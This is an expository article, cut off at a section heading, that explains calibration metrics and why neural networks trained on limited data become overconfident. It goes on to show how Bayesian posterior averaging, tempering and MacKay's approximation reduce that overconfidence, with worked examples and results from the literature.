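# Overconfident predictions in Bayesian neural networks, and whether sampling from the posterior reduces them

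## What are overconfidence and a Bayesian neural network?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs match the known answers in a set of examples. Most networks attach a probability to each prediction, and that probability is often too high. A network is overconfident when it gives its predictions higher probabilities, or narrower intervals, than their observed accuracy supports, and underconfident when it makes the opposite error. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a doctor should take over whenever the network's confidence is low. If the network is highly confident in a wrong diagnosis, the doctor won't take over.

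A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set of trained weights. It predicts by averaging the outputs of many networks sampled from that distribution. When networks that fit the training data equally well favour different answers for a new input, the averaged prediction is less confident than the individual networks are on average, though it can still be more confident than the least certain of them.

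### From scores to probabilities and intervals

A classifier that chooses among $K$ classes first computes $K$ raw scores, or logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential makes every term positive and the division makes them sum to one. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Softmax turns any three numbers into valid probabilities, so the formula doesn't ensure that predictions made with 0.936 confidence are right 93.6% of the time.

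A regression network predicts a quantity, such as the price of a house. To express uncertainty, it can output a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ for each input, which describe a normal distribution. A 95% interval runs from $\mu - 1.96\sigma$ to $\mu + 1.96\sigma$. With a mean of 300,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000, that is roughly 261,000 to 339,000. If such intervals contain the true price only 80% of the time, the network is overconfident.

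### Calibration, the reliability diagram and ECE

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $\hat{P}$ for its confidence and $Y$ for the true class. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Of 100 predictions that a calibrated model makes with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong.

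Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore usually sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the fraction correct. A reliability diagram plots the fraction correct against the average confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence (Huang, 2026, *Foundations of Reliable Inference*). The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may involve only a handful of them.

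Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

where $\mathrm{acc}$ is the fraction correct in a bin and $\mathrm{conf}$ its average confidence. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.95 and are right 85% of the time; the other 40 have confidence 0.70 and are right 65% of the time. Then

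$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.85 - 0.95| + 0.4 \times |0.65 - 0.70| = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08.$$

On average, confidence and accuracy differ by eight percentage points. A gap of this size was common for uncorrected networks of the period. Using 15 bins, Guo and colleagues typically measured gaps of 4 to 10 points on the image and text classifiers they tested.

### Why ECE needs company

ECE depends on the bins. If the 40 less confident predictions in the example were instead right 85% of the time, they would be underconfident by 0.15, and ECE with two bins would be 0.12. With all 100 predictions in a single bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.85, so ECE would be zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that opposite errors can cancel in this way inside any bin.

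Using many narrow bins causes a different problem. Each bin holds fewer predictions, so the measured accuracy is noisier, and the absolute value in the formula counts that noise as error. With one prediction per bin, a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose confidence is always 0.8 would score an ECE of about 0.32. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes binned estimates as biased and highly sensitive to implementation choices. Small differences in ECE between two methods therefore mean little unless both use the same bins and test set, and even then they may not be meaningful.

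This form of ECE also checks only the top class. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, distinguishes checking only the top class from stricter requirements that the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies for each class separately or for all classes jointly. The difference matters when an unlikely outcome, such as a rare but dangerous disease, should affect a decision.

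A deeper problem is that a forecast can be calibrated but useless. If cases are split evenly between two classes, a forecaster who always answers 50% has an ECE of zero but gives no information about which class a particular case belongs to. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* about a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies.

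For this reason researchers report two further scores. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, and the Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(p_{ik} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2$$

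Here $\mathbf{1}[y_i = k]$ is 1 if $k$ is the true class of example $i$ and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both NLL and the Brier score. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) sums the Brier score over classes as above, while Lane also divides by $K$, so two published scores can differ by a factor of $K$ for the same predictions. NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, which means that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities.

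The table compares three forecasters on a task with two equally common classes, assuming that errors are equally frequent in both directions.

| Forecaster | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Right 90% of the time, confidence 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.346 | 0.185 |
| Right 90% of the time, confidence 0.90 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.180 |

The useless constant forecaster has a better ECE than the overconfident one, but it does worse on the other two scores. Lane explains that a strictly proper score equals reliability (the calibration error), minus resolution (how far the outcomes in different groups of forecasts differ from the overall average), plus an uncertainty term that depends only on the data. The Brier score is $0.005 - 0.320 + 0.500 = 0.185$ for the overconfident forecaster and $0 - 0 + 0.500 = 0.500$ for the constant one.

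The split also shows why NLL and Brier cannot replace ECE. Removing all the overconfidence, from the second row to the third, lowers NLL by only 0.02, and a modest gain in accuracy could lower it as much. A method that improves NLL may therefore have improved accuracy, calibration or both. NLL is also sensitive to rare, extreme errors. A probability of 0.001 for the true class adds 6.9 to the sum and a probability of zero makes it infinite, so one mislabelled test example can dominate the average. In the Brier score, a single prediction can add at most 2 to the sum.

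In regression, NLL does the same work for intervals. Apart from a constant, a normal prediction costs

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2 + \log \sigma.$$

A network can lower the second term by shrinking $\sigma$, but this increases the first term for any given error. If the squared ratio averages more than 1 over a test set, the intervals are too narrow.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior and predictive distribution

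Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights. Many other settings would fit a limited set of examples about as well, and they may give different answers on new inputs. Bayesian inference keeps all of them, each weighted by its plausibility. Write $w$ for the weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. The prior $p(w)$ is a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, commonly an independent normal distribution centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the observed training answers; for a classifier, it is the product of the softmax probabilities of the correct labels. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

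$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

Standard training usually minimises the average NLL on the training data plus a penalty on large weights. If the penalty matches the logarithm of the prior, the minimum is the most probable point of the posterior. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel et al., 2020) contrasts this search for one likely model with the Bayesian aim of finding all the likely ones.

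The prediction for a new input $x^*$ is the average over the whole posterior, known as the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p(y^* \mid x^*, w_l), \qquad w_l \sim p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$$

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so the sum on the right approximates it with a Monte Carlo average over $L$ networks drawn at random from the posterior. Suppose four sampled networks give a certain class the probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30. The Bayesian prediction is 0.71, although two of the four networks gave the class a probability of at least 0.95. The sum averages the networks' probabilities rather than their weights, because averaging two good settings of the weights may produce a poor network. For regression, the result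 is a mixture of normal distributions, whose spread includes the differences between the sampled means.

All this requires samples from the posterior. The denominator $p(\mathcal{D})$ is an intractable integral over all the weights. Sampling algorithms don't need to compute it, but for large networks they sample the posterior only approximately, often because they use small random subsets of the data, called mini-batches.

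### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which network weights are right, and more data would reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) quotes the example of a weather forecaster who is very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, so the uncertainty about rain is aleatoric. On another occasion the forecaster's best estimate is 20%, but it rests on little data, so the doubt about the 20% is epistemic. The boundary between the two kinds depends on how one sets up the problem. For example, measuring an additional feature of each input can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible (*JUCAL*, 2026).

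Sampled networks offer a way to estimate the two parts. The entropy $H$ of a distribution, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures how spread out it is, and a common decomposition reads

$$\underbrace{H\!\left[\tfrac{1}{L}\textstyle\sum_l p_l\right]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{L}\textstyle\sum_l H[p_l]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \text{epistemic}$$

where $p_l$ is the prediction of network $l$ and the epistemic part is whatever remains. Take two networks and two classes. If both networks answer 50/50, the total is 0.693 and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives the first class 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the average is again 50/50 and the total is again 0.693, but the aleatoric part is only 0.056. The remaining 0.637 is disagreement between the networks.

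The formula doesn't fully measure what these labels describe. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that researchers have used each word for several distinct quantities. They also point out that, with a finite training set, the term marked aleatoric only estimates the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and the estimate can be far off. If all the sampled networks make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the formula gives a low value for epistemic uncertainty. The distinction is still useful because a Bayesian average is meant to add the epistemic part, which a single network leaves out.

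### Two different temperatures

Researchers often sample from an altered posterior with an extra parameter, the posterior temperature $T$:

$$p_T(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \bigl[p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)\bigr]^{1/T}$$

At $T = 1$, the tempered posterior is the Bayes posterior. A value below 1 gives a cold posterior, which is more concentrated on the most probable weights, and a value above 1 gives a warm posterior, which is more spread out. If the posterior were a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, the tempered version would have variance $Ts^2$, so $T = 0.25$ would halve its standard deviation. As $T$ approaches zero, the distribution shrinks onto its most probable point, and predictions are no longer averaged over different weights. Researchers disagree about whether neural networks need cold posteriors. Wenzel and colleagues got their best predictions below $T = 1$, while Izmailov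 and colleagues, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), found cooling unnecessary.

Some work applies the exponent $1/T$ to the likelihood but not the prior. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) treats this variant as a separate formulation. With a normal prior, the two formulations differ only in the prior's width, because raising a normal density to the power $1/T$ multiplies its variance by $T$. Still, the same temperature can mean different distributions in different papers.

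Temperature scaling differs from posterior temperature, despite the similar name. It takes one trained network, leaves its weights unchanged and divides its raw scores by a single number, also written $T$, before the softmax. This $T$ is the value that minimises NLL on held-out data. With $T = 2$, the scores 4, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100 instead of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the accuracy does too. Posterior temperature changes which networks enter the average, and can also change the predicted class. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) nevertheless titles its section on tempered posteriors "Temperature Scaling".

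### Three questions to keep apart

Claims that sampling cures overconfidence combine three separate questions. The first is whether the sampler is accurate, so that the networks it produces follow the posterior. The second is whether the posterior is calibrated, so that exact draws from it would give probabilities that match observed frequencies. Huang stresses that the calibration benefits of Bayesian learning depend on a well-specified model, meaning one whose assumptions can describe how the data arose. The third is whether sampling works better than methods that need less compute, such as temperature scaling or a deep ensemble, which averages a few networks trained separately from different random starts. The answer to this last question can depend on the comparison chosen. Arbel and colleagues describe one approximate Bayesian method that was significantly better calibrated than its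 ordinary counterpart, but only marginally better once the evaluation included recalibration.

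## Why do networks trained on limited data become overconfident?

Classifiers are usually trained to minimize the average negative log-likelihood (NLL). After a network classifies all its training examples correctly, training can still lower this loss by enlarging the scores. This also makes the network more confident on new inputs, including those it gets wrong, while accuracy barely changes.

### Scores keep growing after the network fits its data

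Take a problem with two classes, and let $s$ be the amount by which the score of the predicted class exceeds the other score. Softmax gives this prediction a confidence of $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. If a group of predictions share the same $s$ and a fraction $a$ of them are right, their average NLL and its slope are

$$\mathrm{NLL}(s) = -a\log\sigma(s) - (1-a)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(s)\bigr), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathrm{NLL}}{ds} = \sigma(s) - a.$$

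The slope of the loss with respect to the score $s$ is confidence minus accuracy, so raising $s$ lowers the loss until confidence matches accuracy, then increases it. On training examples that the network always gets right, the accuracy $a$ is 1. Confidence never quite reaches 1, so the loss keeps falling as $s$ grows. On new examples where the network is right 90% of the time, the loss is lowest at $s = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$.

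| Score $s$ | Confidence | Training NLL (100% right) | Test NLL (90% right) | Confidence minus test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.413 | −0.169 |
| 2.20 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.507 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

An increase from 2.20 to 5 raises the test loss by more than half without changing any predicted class. In the limit, the network assigns probability 1 to every class it predicts, so its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its error rate, which is 10% here.

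Gradient descent reaches this region easily. If every weight and offset in the last layer grows by 10%, all the scores grow by 10% and the ranking of the classes stays the same. When the network already gets every training example right, this growth lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. The growth slows as the training loss flattens, with a slope of only −0.007 at $s = 5$. It stops when training ends or when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, balances the slope.

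Real datasets mix easy and hard examples, so it helps to look at each example's margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. The margin is negative when the network is wrong. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, proved that ECE is at most $K-1$ times the average of $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the lowest margin within a small distance of the input. Training raises the margins of the training examples, which drives this bound towards zero. It does not similarly raise the margins of misclassified test examples, and enlarging all the scores makes those margins more negative. The bound can therefore be large on test data, which allows overconfidence but does not prove it. Morosini and colleagues also trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With one optimiser, Muon, the network had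 unusually large training margins and a training ECE near zero, but was severely overconfident on test images.

Practitioners keep training past this point because accuracy often continues to improve. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs in 100 classes. Test NLL dropped when they cut the learning rate at epoch 250, then got worse over the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, review the wider pattern, called benign overfitting, in which a network with far more parameters than examples fits its training data exactly, including the noise, and still predicts well on new data. Accuracy depends only on which score is highest, so it can stay high even when the scores grow enough to make the probabilities badly wrong.

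### What Guo and colleagues measured in 2017

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two classes. In 2017, Guo and colleagues tested much larger networks on six image datasets and four text datasets. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, an older 5-layer network, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%, while a more accurate 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%. A Wide ResNet on the same task had an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%.

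Guo and colleagues then varied the design of the networks. Adding layers to a ResNet, or filters to each layer, reduced its error but raised ECE substantially. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier, made a 6-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Stronger weight decay lowered ECE, even well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. These results fit the mechanism above, since a larger network can fit its training set more completely and weight decay holds the scores down, but the researchers did not claim to have shown causation.

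Their results also suggest that the amount of data may matter. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each provided 45,000 training images, or 4,500 per class for CIFAR-10 and 450 for CIFAR-100. The 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 4.6% on CIFAR-10 and 16.53% on CIFAR-100. A similar network had an ECE of only 0.44% on a dataset of house numbers with almost 600,000 training images. But these tasks differ in difficulty as well as size. The house-number network misclassified only 1.98% of test images, so it had little room to be overconfident.

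### Newer models, including underconfident ones

The 2017 findings did not hold for every later generation of image classifiers. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that the newest models in 2021 were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions (layers that apply the same small filter across an image). Model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the difference, and they concluded that architecture strongly affects calibration.

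*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three established designs with three newer ones on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were systematically underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (9.4% against 3.8%).

Hekler and colleagues did not isolate a cause, but note that the newer models rely on extensive pretraining and advanced regularisation. With some forms of regularisation, the training loss no longer keeps falling as scores grow. Label smoothing, for example, replaces the training target of 1 with a lower number such as 0.9. In the two-class example, the training loss then has its minimum at a score of 2.20, even if the network fits every example. A network with that score has a confidence of 0.90, so it is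 underconfident if it is right on 97% of new inputs.

Wrong training labels can make a network underconfident. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a language model with about 395 million parameters to choose among named options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. The model was overconfident when trained on clean labels, but when they replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones and left the test labels clean, its average confidence fell below its accuracy in every run. This may be partly because their training procedure adjusts the model's confidence on held-back training rows, some of which also had wrong labels.

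The pattern on ImageNet does not reliably hold on smaller and more specialised datasets. Hekler and colleagues also adapted their six models to four biomedical image collections of about 800 to more than 110,000 images. Convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers on these collections, whether the design was old or new.

Many recent measurements of models that combine language and images use the confidence a model writes in words or digits as part of its answer, rather than its softmax scores. Researchers compare this stated confidence with how often the answers are right. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), most instruction-tuned models and most models trained for reasoning over text were systematically overconfident, with an ECE above 0.25 in the majority of settings. Models trained to reason about images did better. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026)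 reports an ECE of 0.432 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.402 for one with 8 billion, which calibration training reduced to 0.116 and 0.081. Fine-tuning on human ratings may contribute to these errors, since *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which it consistently worsened calibration. The growth of softmax scores doesn't directly explain the errors, because the stated confidence is itself generated text.

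### Overconfidence without too many parameters

The account so far relies on a network large enough to fit its training set perfectly. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) showed that a much smaller model is overconfident too. The paper studied logistic regression, which is in effect a network with no hidden layers. The model has a weight vector $\hat w$ with $d$ entries and predicts class 1 with probability $\sigma(\hat w \cdot x)$. The paper assumed that the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and that the labels are drawn from the same formula with a true vector $w_*$, so the model is well specified. It also assumed many more examples, $n$, than weights.

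Even so, the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1. When $d$ and $n$ grow together and the ratio $d/n$ is small, the gap between confidence and accuracy at level $p$ is approximately

$$p - P(Y = 1 \mid \hat f(x) = p) \;\approx\; C_p \cdot \frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0.$$

Ten times as many examples per weight leave about a tenth of the gap. The reason is visible in the exact expression for the true frequency among inputs that receive the prediction $p$:

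$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat f(x) = p) = \mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w_*\|}{\|\hat w\|}\cos\theta \cdot \sigma^{-1}(p) + \sin\theta\,\|w_*\|\,Z\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the fitted and true vectors, $Z$ is a standard normal variable, and $\sigma^{-1}(p)$ is the score that yields $p$. With limited data, the fitted vector is too long, because it fits accidental patterns as well as real ones, and it points in a slightly wrong direction. Both errors make the first factor smaller than 1, so the true score is on average smaller than the predicted one. The wrong direction also adds the random term in $Z$. This term averages to zero, but it lowers the average probability further because $\sigma$ flattens out at high scores.

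Suppose the true vector has length 1, the fitted vector has length 1.15, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. A prediction of 0.90 corresponds to a score of 2.20, which the first factor reduces to 1.72. Averaging over $Z$ then gives a true frequency of about 0.84.

Bai and colleagues checked the theory by simulation with $d = 100$ and $d/n$ between 0.01 and 0.25, which corresponds to between 10,000 and 400 examples. The model was overconfident at every ratio, its overconfidence grew with the ratio, and the simulated curves nearly matched the theoretical ones. They also fitted logistic regression to five classes of CIFAR-10, using 25,000 images of 3,072 numbers each. It was overconfident on the real labels and more so on artificial labels drawn from a fitted logistic model, for which logistic regression was well specified by construction.

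Whether the error is overconfidence or underconfidence depends on the function used in place of $\sigma$. Bai and colleagues showed that overconfidence follows wherever the function bends downwards, as the logistic function does for all positive scores. They also built a function that bends upwards for small positive scores and got underconfidence, but only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. Their results assume no penalty on the weights, and a penalty generally reduces the gap. If there are fewer examples than weights, the data are typically separable, meaning that some weight vector classifies every example correctly, and the weights grow without limit as in the first mechanism. Deep networks often have far more weights than examples, so the $d/n$ formula doesn't apply to them directly, but the underlying cause does, because a single fitted set of weights doesn't account for epistemic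 uncertainty.

### Far from the training data

Inputs unlike anything in the training set raise a separate problem, which Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, traced to the shape of the network's function. A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0, t)$, so it is zero on one side of a threshold and a straight line on the other. Consider a network with one input $x$ and three such units, where the score of class A minus the score of class B is

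$$s(x) = 2\max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1) - \max(0, -x).$$

The function can bend only where a unit switches on or off, which here is at 0 and 1. It is the straight line $s = x$ to the left of 0 and $s = x + 1$ to the right of 1. If the training inputs lie between −2 and 2, the confidence is 0.953 at $x = 2$, 0.993 at $x = 4$ and 0.99998 at $x = 10$, although the network was not trained on any input beyond 2. Any network of this kind has finitely many bends, so its scores are straight lines past the last one, and the difference between two lines with different slopes grows without limit.

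The same happens with many inputs. Moving from zero in almost any direction eventually leads into an unbounded region where every score is linear. Hein and colleagues proved that the confidence then tends to 1, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in such a region. They consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. Dividing the scores by a fixed temperature makes the slopes less steep but doesn't change the limit. In a network built from bell-shaped functions centred on the training points, however, all scores fade to zero far from those points, so every class gets about the same probability.

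The theorem does not directly cover images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, but the experiments show that overconfidence also occurs at finite distances from the training data. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.949 on its own test images. Its average confidence was still 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on random noise, neither of which belongs to any of its classes. Hein and colleagues also multiplied noise images by increasing factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits. Training the CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise raised its median factor to 45.3, so it still reached high confidence, but only farther from the training data.

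### How overconfidence changes with the amount of data

Ordinary datasets are too small for a clean test of the effect of training-set size because they can't supply unlimited new examples. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) instead used a version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million training images made by a generative model. In the main experiment, networks had to tell cars from trucks. Eight networks were trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images, and were large enough to fit these sets fully. A comparison network was trained on fresh images in every epoch.

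For the eight networks, ECE on test images rose roughly linearly with test error, so the least accurate networks were also the most overconfident. The comparison network's test ECE stayed at about 0.05 or less, even at points in training when its error was high. Overconfidence therefore comes from repeatedly fitting the same limited examples, not from high error alone.

One network trained on 10,000 images was well calibrated after 608 batches, though it still made many errors on test images. By batch 992 its test error had fallen further, but it had started to assign most predictions a confidence of 0.9 or more. At batch 4,032 its training error was near zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error, the limit in the table above. Across several architectures, Carrell and colleagues found that the difference between test ECE and training ECE never exceeded the difference between test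 error and training error. Since training ECE was usually close to zero, a network with no training error and a test error of 12% should have a test ECE of at most about 12%. They observed this pattern in experiments and do not claim that it holds universally.

Each of the eight networks trained for 100 epochs, so those with fewer images also took fewer training steps. Khan and Misri tried to separate the effects of dataset size and training steps in their study of the message-routing model. With the usual four epochs, ECE varied between 4.1% and 9.6% as the training set grew from 143 to 2,818 rows, with no steady trend. They then trained on the small sets for as many steps as on the full one. ECE rose from 6.7% to 20.6% with 143 rows and from 5.3% to 13.1% with 564 rows, while accuracy rose by only about two points. Each result comes from a single run. The procedure also fits its confidence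 adjustment on a tenth of the rows, which is 14 examples at the smallest size, so a poor adjustment may contribute to the errors. Still, the result suggests that small datasets harm calibration most when training is long.

Other studies disagree about how much extra data helps. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) found that larger training sets consistently lowered both error and ECE for every model type and dataset. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), calibration improved mainly with training set size for networks that predict particle physics quantities together with their uncertainty. In *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026), however, classifiers used to infer cosmological parameters from simulated images were about as overconfident with 2 million images as with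 500,000. A gap proportional to $d/n$ would have shrunk to a quarter. Either the gap scales differently with $n$ in these networks, or something other than limited data causes most of their overconfidence. The study leaves open whether ten or more times as much data would help.

A large dataset does not remove uncertainty about the weights either. For models whose parameters the data can determine, epistemic uncertainty shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that this guarantee fails for networks with more parameters than the data can determine. In vision and language tasks, they found that uncertainty still changed predictably with dataset size, but that epistemic uncertainty was typically not negligible even with large datasets.

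## Why should averaging over many networks reduce overconfidence, and when can it fail?

Averaging over the posterior adds the epistemic uncertainty that a single trained network leaves out. If the modelling assumptions hold exactly, the averaged probabilities are calibrated. The proof is short and shows which assumptions matter.

### The calibration guarantee

Imagine a large number of worlds. In each one, the true weights $w_0$ are a random draw from the prior $p(w)$, and the training labels are random draws from the network with those weights. The label $Y$ of a new input $x^*$ comes from the same network. Someone who sees the training data $\mathcal{D}$ and the input, but not $w_0$, should give class $k$ the probability

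$$P(Y = k \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(k \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw = q_k(x^*).$$

The left side is a frequency: among all the worlds with this training set and this input, it is the fraction in which the label is $k$. The right side, $q_k$, is the posterior predictive probability. The two agree for every training set and input, so they also agree in any group of cases with the same stated probability:

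$$P(Y = k \mid q_k = p) = p.$$

Suppose only two networks are possible, each with prior probability 0.5. For every input, network A gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, and network B gives it 0.6. After one training example with label 1, Bayes' rule gives A a weight of $0.9/(0.9+0.6) = 0.6$, so the averaged probability that the next label is 1 is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.78$. To check this, consider 1,000 cases, with each network generating the labels in 500. On average, the first label is 1 in $450 + 300 = 750$ cases, and the second label is also 1 in $405 + 180 = 585$ of those, which is 78%. Using only the network that fits best, A, would give a probability of 0.90, which is 12 percentage points too high.

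The argument rests on four assumptions:

- The true weights follow the prior.
- The likelihood is correct, so that the network with the true weights gives the true label probabilities, and the labels are independent given the inputs and weights.
- New labels depend on their inputs in the same way as the training labels did. The inputs themselves may come from a different distribution, because the equation holds for each $x^*$ separately.
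- The average runs over the exact posterior.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the networks that could be true, and in practice only one of them is. If B is the true network, the next label is 1 only 60% of the time, so a prediction of 0.78 is overconfident, whereas the same prediction is underconfident if A is the true network.

### How averaging lowers confidence

As in the earlier example, two networks that give a class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 average to 0.5. In general, for $L$ networks,

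$$\max_k \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_l(k) \;\le\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \max_k p_l(k),$$

so the average is never more confident than its members are on average. The two sides are equal when all the networks favour the same class. Even then, averaging probabilities gives less confidence than averaging scores. Two networks with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60 have scores of 4.60 and 0.41. The average score, 2.50, corresponds to a probability of 0.92, but the average probability is 0.795. The logistic function flattens at high scores, so the low score pulls the average down further than the high score lifts it.

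Averaging lowers confidence whether or not the networks were too confident to begin with. For example, three networks on a two-class problem might each have a confidence of 0.8 and be right 80% of the time, with independent errors, so each is calibrated. Their average picks the majority class, which is right 89.6% of the time, but its mean confidence is only 0.704, so it is badly underconfident. The calibration guarantee depends on weighting the networks by the posterior, so it does not cover an arbitrary collection of networks.

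### MacKay's approximation

Suppose that, across the posterior, the score for an input follows a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The average of $\sigma(a)$ over this distribution has no closed form. David MacKay, in 1992, used an approximation for neural networks that Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen had published two years earlier. It replaces $\sigma(a)$ with the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$, a curve of nearly the same shape. The average of $\Phi$ over a normal distribution is exactly $\Phi\bigl(m/\sqrt{8/\pi + v}\bigr)$, and converting back to the logistic function gives

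$$P(Y = 1) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

With $m = 4$ and $v = 25$, the square root is 3.29, the score shrinks to 1.22 and the probability is 0.77.

| Variance $v$ of the score | Score after shrinking | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 2.49 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The variance therefore acts like a separate temperature for each input, which is high where the networks disagree and close to 1 where they agree. Temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every input. On two-class problems, the shrunken score keeps its sign, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

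### What Kristiadi and colleagues proved about inputs far from the data

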